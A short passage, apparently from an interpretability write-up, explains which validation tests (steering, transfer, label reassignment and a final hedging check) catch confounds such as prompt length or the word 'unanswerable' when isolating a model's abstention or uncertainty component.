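Which of the third and fourth tests to run first depends on the confound. Prompt length might help classify questions in every dataset without changing whether a model abstains, so steering would detect it but transfer would not. A component for the word "unanswerable" passes both tests if every dataset uses that word, and reassigning the labels is the easiest way to detect it. Researchers need the last test to detect hedging, because a hedging vector can make free text sound uncertain without making the model less sure of its answer.
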